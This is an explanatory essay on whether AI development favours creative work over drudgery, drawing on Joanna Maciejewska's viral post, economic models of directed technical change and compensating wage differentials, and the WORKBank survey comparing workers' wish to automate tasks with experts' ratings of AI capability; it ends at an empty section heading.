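# Does AI development target the tasks people least want to give up?

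## The complaint and the claims it contains

A common complaint about artificial intelligence (AI) is that it writes, draws and programs while people still do the laundry, the cleaning and the paperwork. The complaint is mostly about generative systems, such as ChatGPT, which produces text from a typed request, and DALL·E, which produces pictures. The best-known wording comes from Joanna Maciejewska, a science-fiction and fantasy author and artist in Virginia. On 29 March 2024 she wrote on X, formerly Twitter, that the biggest problem with AI was its direction. "I want AI to do my laundry and dishes," she wrote, so that she would have time for art and writing. Instead, she saw AI doing the creative work and leaving her the chores.

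The post drew nearly 3 million views in under a week, according to Upworthy, a site that collects popular stories. It then spread beyond X. As far as McLin (2024) could reconstruct in *Labor Saving*, the magazine Edge published it, and a photograph of the page ended up on LinkedIn. The Oman Observer's *The AI vs creativity debate* (2024) quoted it in June 2024, and The Express Tribune in Pakistan quoted it later. Romero (2025), who opens *Why I Don't Want AI to Do My Chores* by wishing never to see the quotation again, counted 88,000 likes. In autumn 2026, English (2026) was still arguing, in *We Need Rosie from the Jetsons, Not Another Chatbot*, that the most useful inventions took over unpaid work and that another such invention is overdue.

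A day after her post, Maciejewska added a clarification that most copies leave out. She wanted AI to take over tasks people hate, such as taxes, and was not asking for a laundry robot. This makes the complaint harder to dismiss. The difficulty of building robots might explain why AI leaves physical chores undone, but doing taxes doesn't require a robot. If AI really has left paperwork undone too, there must be some other reason.

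### Four claims in a few lines

The post runs together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim about the technology is that AI is best at creative and communicative work. Whether this is true depends on what "best" is measured against. An AI system can be better at illustration than at folding shirts and still be worse than a good illustrator, and it may be even better at work that gets less attention, such as checking accounts. If tests showed that AI handles tax returns, bookkeeping and scheduling as well as it handles prose, that would count against the claim, because it would suggest that AI is strong at desk work in general, whether people love or hate doing it.

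Surveys of workers can test the claim that people least want to give up this work. The claim would be doubtful if people who write for a living were glad to hand over most of their writing, or if people in unglamorous jobs wanted to keep their work. "Give up" can mean losing the activity or losing paid work. Maciejewska can go on painting for pleasure whatever DALL·E produces, but a paid artist can lose commissions, and clients make that decision regardless of what the artist prefers.

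"Wrong direction" also implies that developers' choices caused the pattern. Evidence that developers had put serious effort into chores and paperwork with little success would count against this, as would evidence that the creative abilities were a by-product of work on something else. One of the first people to answer Maciejewska wrote, in a reply that Upworthy reprinted, that "art and writing are significantly easier for AI than washing dishes." If that is right, the order in which the abilities arrived may reflect difficulty more than anyone's priorities.

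Finally, the post assumes that developers could have chosen otherwise, which is a separate claim from the one about cause. A company may choose to sell an image generator, and so cause a flood of generated pictures, in years when no amount of money would have produced a working laundry robot. Or perhaps nobody chose the overall pattern, but a different research budget would still have changed it. The claim that developers could have chosen otherwise fails if shifting money towards drudgery would have brought little progress. It is also weaker, at least as a charge against any single company, if a developer that stayed out of art and writing would only have left the market to a rival.

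### An illustrator who also sends invoices

A *task* is a unit of work within a job. Suppose an illustrator loves painting book covers for publishers but dreads invoicing them at the end of each month. Painting a cover and preparing an invoice are two of the many tasks in her job.

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A tester might give the system a publisher's brief and ask art directors to compare its cover with a human's. For the invoice, the tester would check the total, the address and the due date. Errors also matter more on the invoice, because an art director can throw away nine bad covers and keep the tenth, but an illustrator cannot send a client nine wrong invoices. Eggers (2026), in *Kann KI endlich den Haushalt machen?*, gives unreliability as a main reason why chatbots have been poor at routine work, since someone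 who asks a chatbot the same open question in several sessions can get quite different answers. A system can therefore look impressive in a single demonstration and still be useless for a task that has to be done correctly every month.

*Exposure* is an estimate of how far AI could perform or speed up a task or a job. A researcher can score it from a task description alone, for example by reading "prepare invoices" and judging that AI could halve the time. *Actual use* is what people do with AI. If the illustrator keeps typing her invoices by hand because she does not trust the software with her clients' details, the task has high exposure but no actual use. By contrast, Eggers, a freelance journalist in Frankfurt, handed much of his bookkeeping to an AI agent, a program that carries out work in several steps with little supervision.

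*Automation* means that AI does a task in a person's place, and *augmentation* means that it helps a person who stays in charge. An agent that writes the illustrator's invoices, sends them and chases late payers automates that work. An image generator augments her work if she uses it to make twenty rough compositions and then paints from the one she likes. The same product can do both. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released DALL·E 2 in 2022, its chief executive, Altman, wrote in *DALL•E 2* that the tool would help illustrators be more creative and could also create a "complete work". Which of these happens depends a good deal on who uses it. A publisher who types the brief into an image generator and prints the result has automated the illustrator's favourite task without asking her.

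### Where the lists of tasks come from

Most research on exposure relies on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The current release of O\*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks, each tied to exactly one occupation. A task counts as "core" if it reaches 67% on relevance to the occupation and a mean importance rating of 3.0. The others are "supplemental".

O\*NET has no separate entry for illustrators. It groups them with muralists, blacksmiths and ice carvers under *Fine Artists, Including Painters, Sculptors, and Illustrators*. VaView's page of the same name, which reproduces an earlier release of the list, gives 32 tasks, from sketching cartoon characters to taking old varnish off paintings. Invoicing is not among them, and the nearest task is drawing up project budgets. Invoices appear instead in O\*NET's *Billing and Posting Clerks*. So a study that compares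 loved and hated work by adding up the tasks O\*NET lists for artists will count the painting but miss the billing, which a self-employed illustrator might most like to lose.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. BEHAVIOR-1K, for instance, tests simulated robots on 1,000 everyday activities, and its makers surveyed people about what they would like a robot to do for them. Benchmarks can also influence what researchers work on next. OpenAI (2016) wrote in a statement of its technical goals that it needed a metric to "measure our progress and focus our research."

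### What counts as drudgery

Drudgery is work that people would rather not do, but their reasons can differ greatly. The illustrator's invoices are repetitive, but she needs them to get paid. Filling in a form with details the publisher already has is pointless, and it may be better to abolish the form than to build an AI system to fill it in. Scrubbing a burnt pan is physically unpleasant and clearing a blocked machine can be dangerous, and software that handles invoices can't do either task.

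Roboticists have long justified their work by saying that robots will take over "dull, dirty and dangerous" jobs. For *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues collected 919 robotics publications from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase. Only 2.7% defined any of the three words, and only 8.7% named a job. The jobs named most often were pilot, soldier and farmer, which are not the jobs that first come to mind as drudgery. The paper takes its definitions from social science. Dull work is repetitive and leaves the worker little autonomy. Dirty work carries a physical, social or moral stigma. Dangerous work injures people or puts them at risk of harm.

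Refuse collection fits the description of dull, dirty and dangerous work. In the United States its rate of injury and illness is 3.6 times the national average, the public gives it low prestige, and 57% of collectors report making repetitive motions continually. Yet the field studies that Nakajima and colleagues review also found collectors who enjoyed the variety of the work, the company of their crew and the people on their routes. A truck with a mechanical arm spares collectors' backs, but it needs only one worker, who operates a joystick from the cab and no longer has the company of a crew. A designer who knew only that the job was dull, dirty and dangerous would overlook that loss.

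Tastes in housework vary too. For the survey behind BEHAVIOR-1K, 1,949 people each rated 50 activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. *Why Automate This?*, by Ray, Pang and colleagues, compares these ratings with a national survey of how Americans spend their time and how they feel while doing so. The time spent on an activity was almost unrelated to the wish to automate it, with a correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Activities that people were happier doing tended to get lower ratings, with a moderate correlation of −0.36. Different people answered the two surveys, so this correlation compares activities and cannot show that the people who disliked a chore were the ones who wanted it automated.

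Of twenty household activities, cleaning up the kitchen ranked second for automation and laundry seventh, so Maciejewska chose her examples well. Cooking ranked last, although it took the most time. Men ranked laundry considerably higher than women did, and they do much less of it.

Some people do laundry for a living. McLin asks why paid domestic workers should be more deserving of automation than knowledge workers, and points out that hiring someone to do the washing also frees time for art. The blogger Assistant Village Idiot (2024) is blunter in *Laundry, Dishes, Art, Writing*, calling it snobbish to rank one's own hobby above the livelihoods of millions. The charge is a little unfair to Maciejewska, who was writing about her own chores and whose clarification was about tasks people hate. But it does apply to anyone who turns her post into a rule about which jobs should be automated.

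### The two quickest replies

The quickest reply was that washing machines and dishwashers already exist. Assistant Village Idiot adds that people responded to these machines by acquiring more clothes, dishes and rooms, which created more housework (the history of household appliances bears on how far this is true). Romero dislikes the original post, but he answers the simple version of the reply by noting that the machines do only part of the job, since someone still has to load the dishwasher and put the dishes away. Housework is also far from over, as working-age adults in rich countries still spend an estimated three to four hours a day on unpaid domestic work, including childcare, according to a British Academy article. The reply also does not address Maciejewska's mention of taxes.

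The other quick reply disputes the word "targets", which suggests that AI developers intended to take over the work people love. Perhaps nobody did, and the goals OpenAI published in June 2016 are some evidence against such an intention. The second goal on the list was a robot that could do basic housework, and OpenAI's founders expected that learning algorithms could eventually be made reliable enough for the job. They also wanted to build an agent that understood language, but they saw no promising algorithms yet for carrying on a conversation.

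Altman's own forecasts followed the same pattern. According to Fortune (2023), in 2014 he described a future in which AI did impressive technical work and creativity remained human. By 2022 he was writing that conventional wisdom had expected AI to reach physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and only "maybe someday" creative work, but that the order now looked likely to be reversed. Some people held the older expectation for longer. Fortune (2024) reported that in June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, still thought "strictly repetitive" jobs were the most likely to disappear.

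This evidence comes from one company, and a published list of goals does not show how the company spent its money. It is still decent evidence that OpenAI did not set out to automate art and leave the dishes to people, but much weaker evidence that choice played no part. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 deliberately, and Altman wrote in the announcement that AI would make some jobs "not very relevant". A developer can foresee an effect without aiming for it and go ahead anyway. Many developers, each backing whatever works and sells, could also produce the pattern together without any of them wanting it.

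## What economic models say about which tasks get automated

Economists have a theory of how firms can push technology in one direction without any of them choosing it, even though each firm just backs whatever works and sells. It starts from John Hicks's 1932 argument that when one input to production becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this *induced innovation*. For example, if wages rise faster than the price of machinery, inventors should put more effort into saving labour.

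The argument is intuitive but incomplete. A dollar saved on coal is worth as much to a factory as a dollar saved on wages, so an inventor can't tell from a high wage alone where the next dollar is easiest to save. Economists in the 1960s tried to build the idea into models of growth. According to Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023), they relied on ad hoc rules for how technology responds, and the choice of rule largely determined the result. From the late 1990s, economists replaced these rules with a calculation of profit. The best-known model of this kind is in Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002).

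### Which machine should an inventor design?

Suppose an economy has Z graduates and L non-graduates. Each group makes its own good, using its own machines. There are N_Z machine designs for graduates and N_L for non-graduates, so the ratio N_Z/N_L measures how far technology leans towards graduates. An inventor gets a monopoly on each new machine they design, and must decide which group to design for.

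The relative profit from the two choices is

π_Z/π_L = (p_Z/p_L)^(1/β) · (Z/L)

where π is the profit from one more design, p is the price of the good that the group makes, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is labour's share in making it. The first term is the *price effect*. Machines that help to make an expensive good are worth more, which favours the scarcer group, because scarcity keeps the price of its good high. The second term is the *market size effect*. A design for graduates sells more copies if there are more graduates to use it.

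These effects pull against each other, since an extra graduate enlarges the market for graduates' machines but also lowers the price of what graduates make. How far the price falls depends on how readily buyers switch between the two goods:

p_Z/p_L = ((1−γ)/γ)^(βε/σ) · (N_Z·Z / N_L·L)^(−β/σ)

Here γ is the weight of the non-graduates' good in total output, and 1−γ is the weight of the graduates' good. The *elasticity of substitution* between the goods, ε, is the percentage by which buyers shift their relative purchases when the relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity of substitution between the two groups of workers, σ, equals 1 + β(ε−1). Employers can replace one group with the other fairly easily when σ is above 1, but mostly need the two groups together when it is below 1.

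Putting the price equation into the profit equation gives

π_Z/π_L = ((1−γ)/γ)^(ε/σ) · (N_Z/N_L)^(−1/σ) · (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

The middle term has a negative exponent, so each new design for graduates makes the next one less profitable. This keeps research from going entirely to one side.

One more ingredient is how easy the research is. Let η be the number of designs that a dollar of research yields for graduates, divided by the number it yields for non-graduates. Researchers move between the two fields until a dollar earns the same in both, which happens when η · (π_Z/π_L) = 1. Solving for the ratio of designs gives

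N_Z/N_L = η^σ · ((1−γ)/γ)^ε · (Z/L)^(σ−1)

The 2023 paper contains a more general equation that also includes markups, resource prices and a tendency for past research to make further research easier. Without those additions, it reduces to this one.

This example assumes equal weights (γ = 0.5), equally easy research (η = 1) and four graduates for every non-graduate. If σ is 2, the market size effect outweighs the price effect, so the ratio of designs for graduates to designs for non-graduates is 4, and inventors work mainly for the larger group. If σ is 0.5, the price effect is stronger, so the ratio is 4^(−0.5), or 0.5, and inventors work mainly on machines for the scarcer non-graduates.

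In the second case, better machines for non-graduates raise demand for graduates instead of benefiting non-graduates, because with σ at 0.5 the graduates' good becomes the bottleneck. In both cases, the shift in technology makes graduates' relative wage twice what it would be if N_Z and N_L were equal. This is an instance of Acemoglu's more general result that technology shifts to favour whichever factor becomes more abundant.

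### When progress is easier in one kind of work

The term η^σ bears most directly on the complaint about art and laundry. The following example is an illustration, not a published result. N_Z stands for AI tools for writing and pictures, and N_L for AI tools for paperwork. The two markets have equal size and weight, so only η matters. A dollar of research goes three times as far on writing and pictures, perhaps because examples are abundant or because researchers can test results cheaply. Technology then ends up leaning towards writing and pictures by 9 to 1 if σ is 2, by 3 to 1 if σ is 1, and by only about 1.7 to 1 if σ is 0.5.

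An advantage in the ease of research shrinks unless the two kinds of output can replace each other. If they can, it grows, because research money goes to the easier field and buyers switch to its output. An illustrated story can't replace clean clothes or a completed tax return, which suggests that σ is below 1 for at least some of the comparisons people make when they complain about AI. In that case, progress on pictures should make the remaining chores relatively more valuable to automate, and research should start to move towards them. The model therefore supports the complaint less than it might seem to. It can explain a lopsided start, but it can explain a large and lasting gap only if σ is high or if something prevents developers from profiting from the value of getting rid of chores.

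The gap would be larger if past progress in a field gave it an advantage in later research. Acemoglu calls this *path dependence* and measures it with δ, which is 0 when there is no such advantage. The exponent on η then becomes σ/(1−δσ). Using patents from 66 countries, Acemoglu estimates σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23 for automation technologies compared with others. If those values applied to the illustration, which nobody has shown, a twofold advantage in ease would become a lead of roughly seven to one. If δσ were greater than 1, research would end up entirely in one field, and from almost any starting point the early leader would keep its lead.

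Applying the 2002 model to AI also calls for care because technology in the model makes a group of workers more productive, whereas AI may do their work instead. Economists often get a rough model of automation by treating the two factors as capital and labour, but this leaves out which tasks machines take.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models tasks directly. Each task produces data as people or machines carry it out, and the data make machines better at that task. The gap between data-rich tasks and the rest can keep widening if the elasticity of substitution (how easily tasks substitute for each other) is greater than one divided by the returns to data (how strongly extra data raise productivity). With returns of 0.5, for example, the elasticity would have to exceed 2. Below that threshold, every task eventually becomes cost-effective to automate, although the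 last ones take a very long time.

Data from one task can also help a system learn related tasks. If chains of related tasks connect the whole economy, every task is eventually automated, whatever the starting point. Until then, a core of well-connected tasks can be automated well before the rest. Drafting a letter and filling in a form seem closely related, for example, but neither seems likely to help a system much with folding a shirt.

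Farboodi and colleagues also find that the market almost always gets the direction wrong, because firms ignore how the data they generate will help everyone later. But the error isn't always the one Maciejewska's post would suggest. A planner would put more capital into data-poor tasks than the market does when tasks are complements, but even less when they are strong substitutes.

### Where enjoyment enters

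None of these equations includes a term for whether people enjoy the work. Enjoyment can still affect the direction of technology if it affects wages, and there is an old argument that it does. Adam Smith observed that public hangmen earned more because their work was so unpleasant. Economists use the term *compensating differential* for the extra pay that an unpleasant job must offer, or the pay that people give up for a pleasant one.

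Sherwin Rosen set out the modern theory in a 1986 survey, and *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) works through its simplest case. Workers are equally productive but differ in how much they mind dirt, and so in how much extra pay would make a dirty job as good as a clean one. Firms differ in how much cleaning up would cost per worker. The market settles on a single wage premium for dirty jobs. Workers who would accept less than the premium take those jobs, and firms that can clean up for less than the premium do so.

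The same argument applies to AI if firms automate the unpleasant part of a job instead of cleaning it up. If a firm must pay an extra $3 an hour to fill a job full of data entry, software that removes the data entry for $2 an hour is worth buying. An illustrator who accepts lower pay because she enjoys painting is cheap to employ, so replacing her with a machine saves less. If compensating differentials work well, they would pull AI towards drudgery and away from valued tasks, which makes the pattern people complain about harder to explain.

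The theory that unpleasant jobs pay more assumes that workers and firms have perfect information, and the evidence for it is patchy. In the 1970s, Robert Lucas matched a government dictionary covering more than 14,000 jobs to data on hourly earnings. Repetitive work did appear to pay a premium, but jobs that required physical strength generally paid less, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Brown reviewed studies of this kind in *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market* (1980) and found some clear support along with "an uncomfortable number of exceptions." The usual defence is that the studies miss differences in ability. On this view, people who can earn more accept somewhat lower pay for comfortable jobs, so the bad jobs go to people who would be badly paid anywhere. Brown used data that controlled better for such differences, but the estimates did not become much more plausible.

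Rosen, in a passage that Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012) reproduces, gave this effect of income as the fundamental reason why low-paid jobs tend to be the worst ones. A cleaner may earn more than she would in a pleasanter job open to her and still earn little, and an employer deciding whether to buy a robot looks at her whole wage. So even if the defence is right and the premium exists, it may be far too small to make her work a better target for AI than a well-paid job that people like.

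The premium also reflects only how much the job bothers a worker who is just barely willing to take it. Others in the job may mind it much less, and people who have avoided it may mind it much more. The same problem applies to pleasant work. An illustrator who would have painted a book cover for half her fee gets a large benefit that isn't reflected in the cover's price. If the publisher switches to an image generator, she loses that benefit, but the loss doesn't appear in the publisher's costs.

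### When the buyer has no reason to care

The incentive to automate drudgery depends on workers being able to demand higher pay for tasks they dislike. Workers with few other offers can't, so a firm may get unpleasant work done cheaply and have little reason to automate it. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) cites work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on wages that bargaining or minimum-wage rules raise above what workers could earn elsewhere. This gap makes replacing those workers more attractive. Workers who have won good pay may therefore attract automation whether or not they like their tasks.

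Most employees also get one wage for many tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a studio pays an illustrator $40 an hour for 30 hours of painting and 10 hours of paperwork a week. One tool would save $600 a week by halving her painting time, and another would save $400 by doing all her paperwork. If the tools cost the same, the studio buys the painting tool, because an hour of her time costs $40 whatever she does with it. It would buy the paperwork tool instead only if she could demand at least $200 a week more to work with less painting than to work without paperwork. She could demand that only if she had another offer or the studio was afraid of losing her.

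Employers may not know which tasks their staff would keep. Valenzuela-Stookey models a firm with two tasks, a machine, and workers whose preferences only they know. The firm cares about those preferences because overloaded workers burn out and leave, so it offers them a menu of assignments to learn which work they mind least. When the firm already has a good idea of their preferences, automating one task makes it easier to get the other done and reduces the surplus that workers generate. When it knows little, some kinds of automation have the opposite effects, because the firm relied partly on the mix of tasks to sort workers, and a narrower mix makes sorting harder. The baseline model holds wages fixed, so it suits short-run decisions inside a firm better than the long-run direction of research.

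Automating unpaid housework saves no wages, so the reward for inventing a machine to do it depends on what households will pay. A family may lose much of every evening to chores and still have only a few hundred dollars to spend on a machine. If one person does the chores and another controls the spending, the household may be willing to pay less than the machine would be worth to the person who would use it.

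A buyer who isn't the worker might still care whether the worker enjoys the task. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, tested this with 200 people who played managers. For each project, participants saw how accurate an AI system and a human worker would be, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with the alternative. They then assigned the project to the AI or the worker. On average, it took about 35 points of enjoyment, on a scale up to 100, to outweigh a 10-point advantage in accuracy. Participants were more willing to spare a worker an unpleasant project than to save a pleasant one for them.

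In a second experiment with 600 people, it took about 30 points of enjoyment to outweigh the same 10-point advantage when the stakes were low, and 61 when they were high. Collins and colleagues also gave the task to 21 language models, and at high stakes 11 of them behaved as though almost no amount of enjoyment could outweigh accuracy. The human results are evidence that buyers aren't indifferent to whether workers enjoy a task. But these managers had no budget to protect, and the researchers told them exactly how the worker felt, whereas a publisher choosing between an illustrator and an image generator has to stay within a budget and usually doesn't know how the illustrator feels about the work.

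### General reasons for a wrong direction

In a 2023 paper, Acemoglu asks more broadly whether the market picks the right direction for technology. He argues that competing firms and scientists are best placed to experiment, but that their incentives can be skewed in systematic ways. Some technologies harm people who neither buy nor sell them. Some carry higher markups, which attract more research than their benefits justify. Researchers may also pursue whatever brings prestige. In AI, Acemoglu suggests, that has often meant matching human performance, which favours automation over tools that help workers. Markets also ignore effects on inequality, which are central to a separate welfare model by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Finally, firms may all settle on one approach when another would have served everyone better.

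The calculations include only the harms and the markups. For automation, the harm is the loss of wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. Studies find that people who lose their jobs see their wages fall by about 15% on average. If a machine replaces someone who earns $30 an hour and could earn $25.50 in another job, the firm saves $30 an hour, but $4.50 of that is pay the worker loses. Combining this gap with estimates of how robots affect employment, Acemoglu calculates that the best ratio of automation technology to other technology would be 18% lower than the one the market produces. The difference costs about 1% of consumption. If only half of workers earn more than they could elsewhere, the figures fall to 9% and 0.2%. Acemoglu asks readers to treat these numbers with "ample caution", and the results vary widely across alternative specifications, with a few implying that the best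 ratio is less than half the market's.

The calculation leaves out enjoyment, which could be counted among the effects outside the sale. If a painter loses work she loves and her wage never reflected how much she loved it, that is another harm outside the sale. There would also be a benefit outside the sale from automating a task that someone hates, in a job that never paid extra for it. Adding both effects would change the question from how much automation there should be to which tasks it should cover. As it stands, the 2023 paper gives reasons to expect too much automation, but no particular reason to expect it in the wrong tasks.

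The point about prestige could matter more for the complaint than its brief treatment suggests, since researchers might well admire a machine that writes poems more than one that reconciles receipts. Economic models aren't much help here. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that these models usually treat the direction of technology as a response to input prices or policy, and seldom account for the leaderboards, benchmarks and publishing habits that guide AI researchers.

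### What workers choose for themselves

In the models described so far, an inventor or an employer chooses which tasks to automate. But anybody with a browser can use a chatbot, and many employees started doing so without asking. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between several tasks and can use an AI tool if she spends some of that time supervising it.

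The important quantity is a task's *shadow price*, which is how much the worker's total output would rise if she got slightly more of it done. This can differ greatly from the time she spends on the task. In the version of the model with explicit formulas, the shadow price rises with how much the job requires the task, θ, and falls with the worker's skill at it, s. It is proportional to θ/s raised to a power that gets smaller as the worker and the job get more flexible.

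For example, the illustrator who also sends invoices might need a level of 8 at painting and 2 at invoicing, while her skill is 8 at painting and 0.5 at invoicing. With middling flexibility (a power of one half), she spends 80% of her time painting and 20% on invoices. But the ratio of required level to skill (θ/s) is 1 for painting and 4 for invoicing, so an extra unit of invoicing is worth twice as much to her as an extra unit of painting. In the model, she therefore gains more from an invoicing tool than from an equally capable image generator, though a researcher who looked only at her timesheet would expect her to want the image generator.

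A tool rarely helps with just one task, so Koren and colleagues describe it by its *direction*, the mix of tasks it performs, and its *capability*, how much of that mix it produces per hour of supervision. The worker adopts it when

χ · cos φ > ϱ

where χ is capability, φ is the angle between the tool's mix and her shadow prices, and ϱ is the value of what she produces in an hour on her own. A small angle means that the tool does what she is short of. An image generator may draw far better than an accountant, but the angle is so wide that the accountant has no use for it at work.

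The condition describes a cone of acceptable tools around the worker's shadow prices, which widens quickly as a tool's capability rises above ϱ. If capability is 1% above ϱ, she adopts the tool only if its mix lies within about 8 degrees of her needs. The limit is about 25 degrees at 10% above ϱ and 60 degrees at double ϱ. A small improvement near the threshold can therefore lead to many new uses in a short time. Past the threshold, there is usually a range in which she uses the tool for part of her work and does the rest herself. Koren and colleagues expect quick and sometimes complete adoption in flexible jobs such as software and journalism, and slower, more partial adoption in rigid ones such as medicine and aviation.

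This model leaves out enjoyment too, because the worker only maximises output. Enjoyment might still affect her choices through skill, since people are often better at what they like. If the illustrator is bad at invoices partly because she hates them, her shadow prices will favour automating them. That link is a guess, and plenty of people are very good at work they can't stand. If she is self-employed, she might also refuse a tool that paints faster because she wants to paint, a choice employees often don't have. The model also takes the available tools as given. A worker who most wants an invoicing agent may still adopt an image generator if that is the only tool good enough to be worth her time.

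### Predictions that evidence could test

The models disagree about what should predict AI's strengths, which makes them more useful than if they all told the same story.

- If compensating differentials guide development, AI should be stronger, and investment heavier, in tasks that workers want to hand over, at least where those tasks command extra pay. Finding no relation, or the opposite one, would suggest that workers' dislike isn't reaching developers through wages.
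- If ease of progress is what matters, AI should do well wherever data are plentiful and results are easy to check. Bookkeeping that meets both conditions should go as well as illustration, and once researchers account for data and checking, how much people like a task should add little.
- Investment should follow the money that buyers would save or spend, and not the hours that people work. Housework is the clearest test, because it takes so many hours and carries no wage.
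- Freelancers who choose their own tools should hand over tasks that they are bad at and can't avoid. Employees in the same occupation, whose employers choose for them, should lose whichever tasks save the most paid time. If both groups give up the same tasks, it matters less who does the choosing than the models imply.
- A lasting change in prices or policy should shift what inventors work on, more slowly where past research has built up a lead. Should the mix of AI capabilities stay the same whatever happens to the incentives, technical difficulty would be the better explanation, and the claim that developers could have chosen otherwise would be in trouble.

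## What workers want to keep, compared with what AI can do

To check whether AI is better at the work people want to lose or the work they want to keep, researchers need to measure both how much the people who do a task want to hand it over and how well AI can do it. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) collected both measurements for 844 tasks in a database called WORKBank.

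### How WORKBank asks the question

Shao and colleagues started with O\*NET's list of tasks. They used a language model to select occupations that mainly involve computers and tasks that can be finished on one, then kept only the tasks that workers do more than once a month. This left 2,131 tasks. The final 844 come from the 104 occupations in which at least ten workers answered. Because the first step excluded washing, cleaning and lifting, WORKBank can be used to test the complaint about art and paperwork, but not the part about laundry.

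The 1,500 workers took part between January and May 2025. Most were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies. The workers first described their work aloud. Then, for each task they recognised from their own job, they rated how worried they would be about losing the job if AI could do the task, and how much they enjoyed the task, leaving salary aside. After that, they answered the main question: if an AI system could do the task completely, "how much do you want it to do it for you?" Their rating, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), is the worker's *automation desire*.

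Workers are less likely to answer that question carelessly if they have just thought about losing their jobs. But if they have just said they enjoy a task, they may want to sound consistent, which would make enjoyment look more important than it is.

Fifty-two AI researchers and engineers rated how completely current AI agents could do each task, on the same five-point scale. Each task received ratings from at least two of them. They relied on their knowledge of existing systems rather than tests. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on a measure where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

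### What workers would hand over

Workers' average desire for automation was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of tasks. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. When workers gave a rating of 3 or higher, the reason they chose most often (69% of the time) was that automation would free them for higher-value work. They called the task repetitive or tedious in 47% of these cases and stressful in 26%.

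In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. An art director who wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious added, "No content creation." Another would let AI summarise a to-do list but would never use it to replace artists. Maciejewska drew much the same division in her post.

Tax preparers rated their desire to hand over scheduling client appointments at 5.00, the maximum, and payroll clerks rated correcting past pay errors at 4.60. Near the bottom of the list, editors rated writing articles at 1.60 and graphic designers rated creating designs at 1.78. Editors, graphic designers, video game designers, and producers and directors account for half of the twenty tasks that workers least wanted to hand over.

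The other half of those twenty tasks fits the complaint less well. Ticket agents wanted to keep tracing lost baggage (1.50), librarians wanted to keep cataloguing books (1.67), and accountants wanted to keep preparing and examining accounts (1.75). Graphic designers wanted to keep keying information into a computer to create layouts (1.67) as much as they wanted to keep the designs themselves. The individual scores are shaky. Only ten tax preparers took part, for example, so their perfect 5.00 comes from at most ten people. Still, an outsider guessing which tasks workers value would have missed several of these.

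Workers had less desire to automate tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and tasks whose loss they thought would endanger their job (−0.22). Enjoyment accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how tasks rank by desire for automation. The second correlation suggests that people may want to keep a task because they need the pay. A ticket agent, for example, may not enjoy handling lost baggage but still suspect that it keeps her employed.

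### Where wishes and abilities meet

In WORKBank, experts rated AI as slightly more capable at the tasks workers wanted to automate, a weak positive correlation of 0.17. The correlation would be negative if AI were strongest at the work people least want to give up.

Shao and colleagues divide the tasks into four zones, according to whether desire and capability are high or low. An appendix gives the share of tasks in each zone.

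| | AI more capable | AI less capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers more willing to hand over** | "Green Light": 43.1% | "R&D Opportunity": 12.7% |
| **Workers less willing to hand over** | "Red Light": 31.6% | "Low Priority": 12.6% |

Developers can expect a welcome for tools in the Green Light zone. The R&D Opportunity zone contains work that people would gladly lose but that AI could not yet do well. In the Red Light zone AI is capable but workers would rather keep the work, so a tool may meet resistance. Tasks in the Low Priority zone are neither wanted nor within reach. (The dividing line for desire is a little more generous than "above 3", because it puts 55.8% of tasks on the willing side.)

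The experts put 77% of the tasks that workers were more willing to hand over on the capable side, and 72% of the tasks they were less willing to hand over, a small difference that fits the weak correlation. So for desk work in early 2025, the complaint was right that AI could do a great deal of what people wanted to keep, since nearly a third of all tasks fall in the Red Light zone. But it was wrong that AI could do these tasks instead of the paperwork, because the experts rated AI as capable of most tasks in both groups.

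One reason not to rely too heavily on the 0.17 correlation is that the ratings are noisy. Shao and colleagues found that, after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5% of the variation in ratings was between tasks rather than between people. Two people who do the same task can easily disagree more than the average editor and the average payroll clerk. Because the average task has at most about eight ratings, only roughly 30% of the variation in task averages reflects real differences between tasks. A true correlation of about 0.3 could therefore appear as 0.17, so correcting for noise makes the result less favourable to the complaint.

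The other reason is that workers' wishes may depend on what they think AI can do. When workers described how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed fears or negative feelings, and the most common worry in that group (45%) was that AI isn't accurate or reliable enough. An accountant who expects AI to make mistakes in the accounts will want to keep doing them, however dull the work is. If many workers reason like this, their wishes will correlate slightly with AI's abilities even if no developer considered them. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that unpleasant work attracts automation because it costs employers more. WORKBank also doesn't record whether workers are paid extra for the tasks they dislike.

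Workers can also want help with a task without wanting to give it up. Shao and colleagues asked how much human involvement each task needed, from H1 (AI handles it alone) to H5 (AI can't function without continuous human involvement). In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose H3, an equal partnership. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. Editors were the only occupation to choose H5 most often. The experts rated 16 occupations as mostly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of a task a person should keep, which a list of loved and hated tasks doesn't show.

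### Producing text and dealing with people

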